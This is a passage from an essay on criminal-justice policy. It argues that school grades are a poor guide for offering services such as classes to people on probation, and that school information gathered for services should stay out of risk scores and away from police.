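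Hellman's objection doesn't apply to using grades to offer services. A probation officer who offers someone a class because he did badly at school is not compounding an injustice, and may be repairing part of the damage. But grades are a poor way to find out who needs the class. In the 2005 figures, Black graduates in the second-lowest quarter for grades scored lower in mathematics than white graduates in the lowest quarter. An officer who offered math classes only to people with the worst grades would therefore miss many Black graduates with a greater need for them. A short test of reading and arithmetic would show what a person can do now, and the officer wouldn't need to ask about high school.

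Help can also turn into supervision. If a court orders a man to attend a class and jails him for missing it, his schooling has increased his punishment after all. In Pasco, deputies who were supposed to mentor children were also expected to collect intelligence on them. School information that staff gather to offer services should therefore stay out of the risk score and away from the police, and classes should be voluntary where possible.
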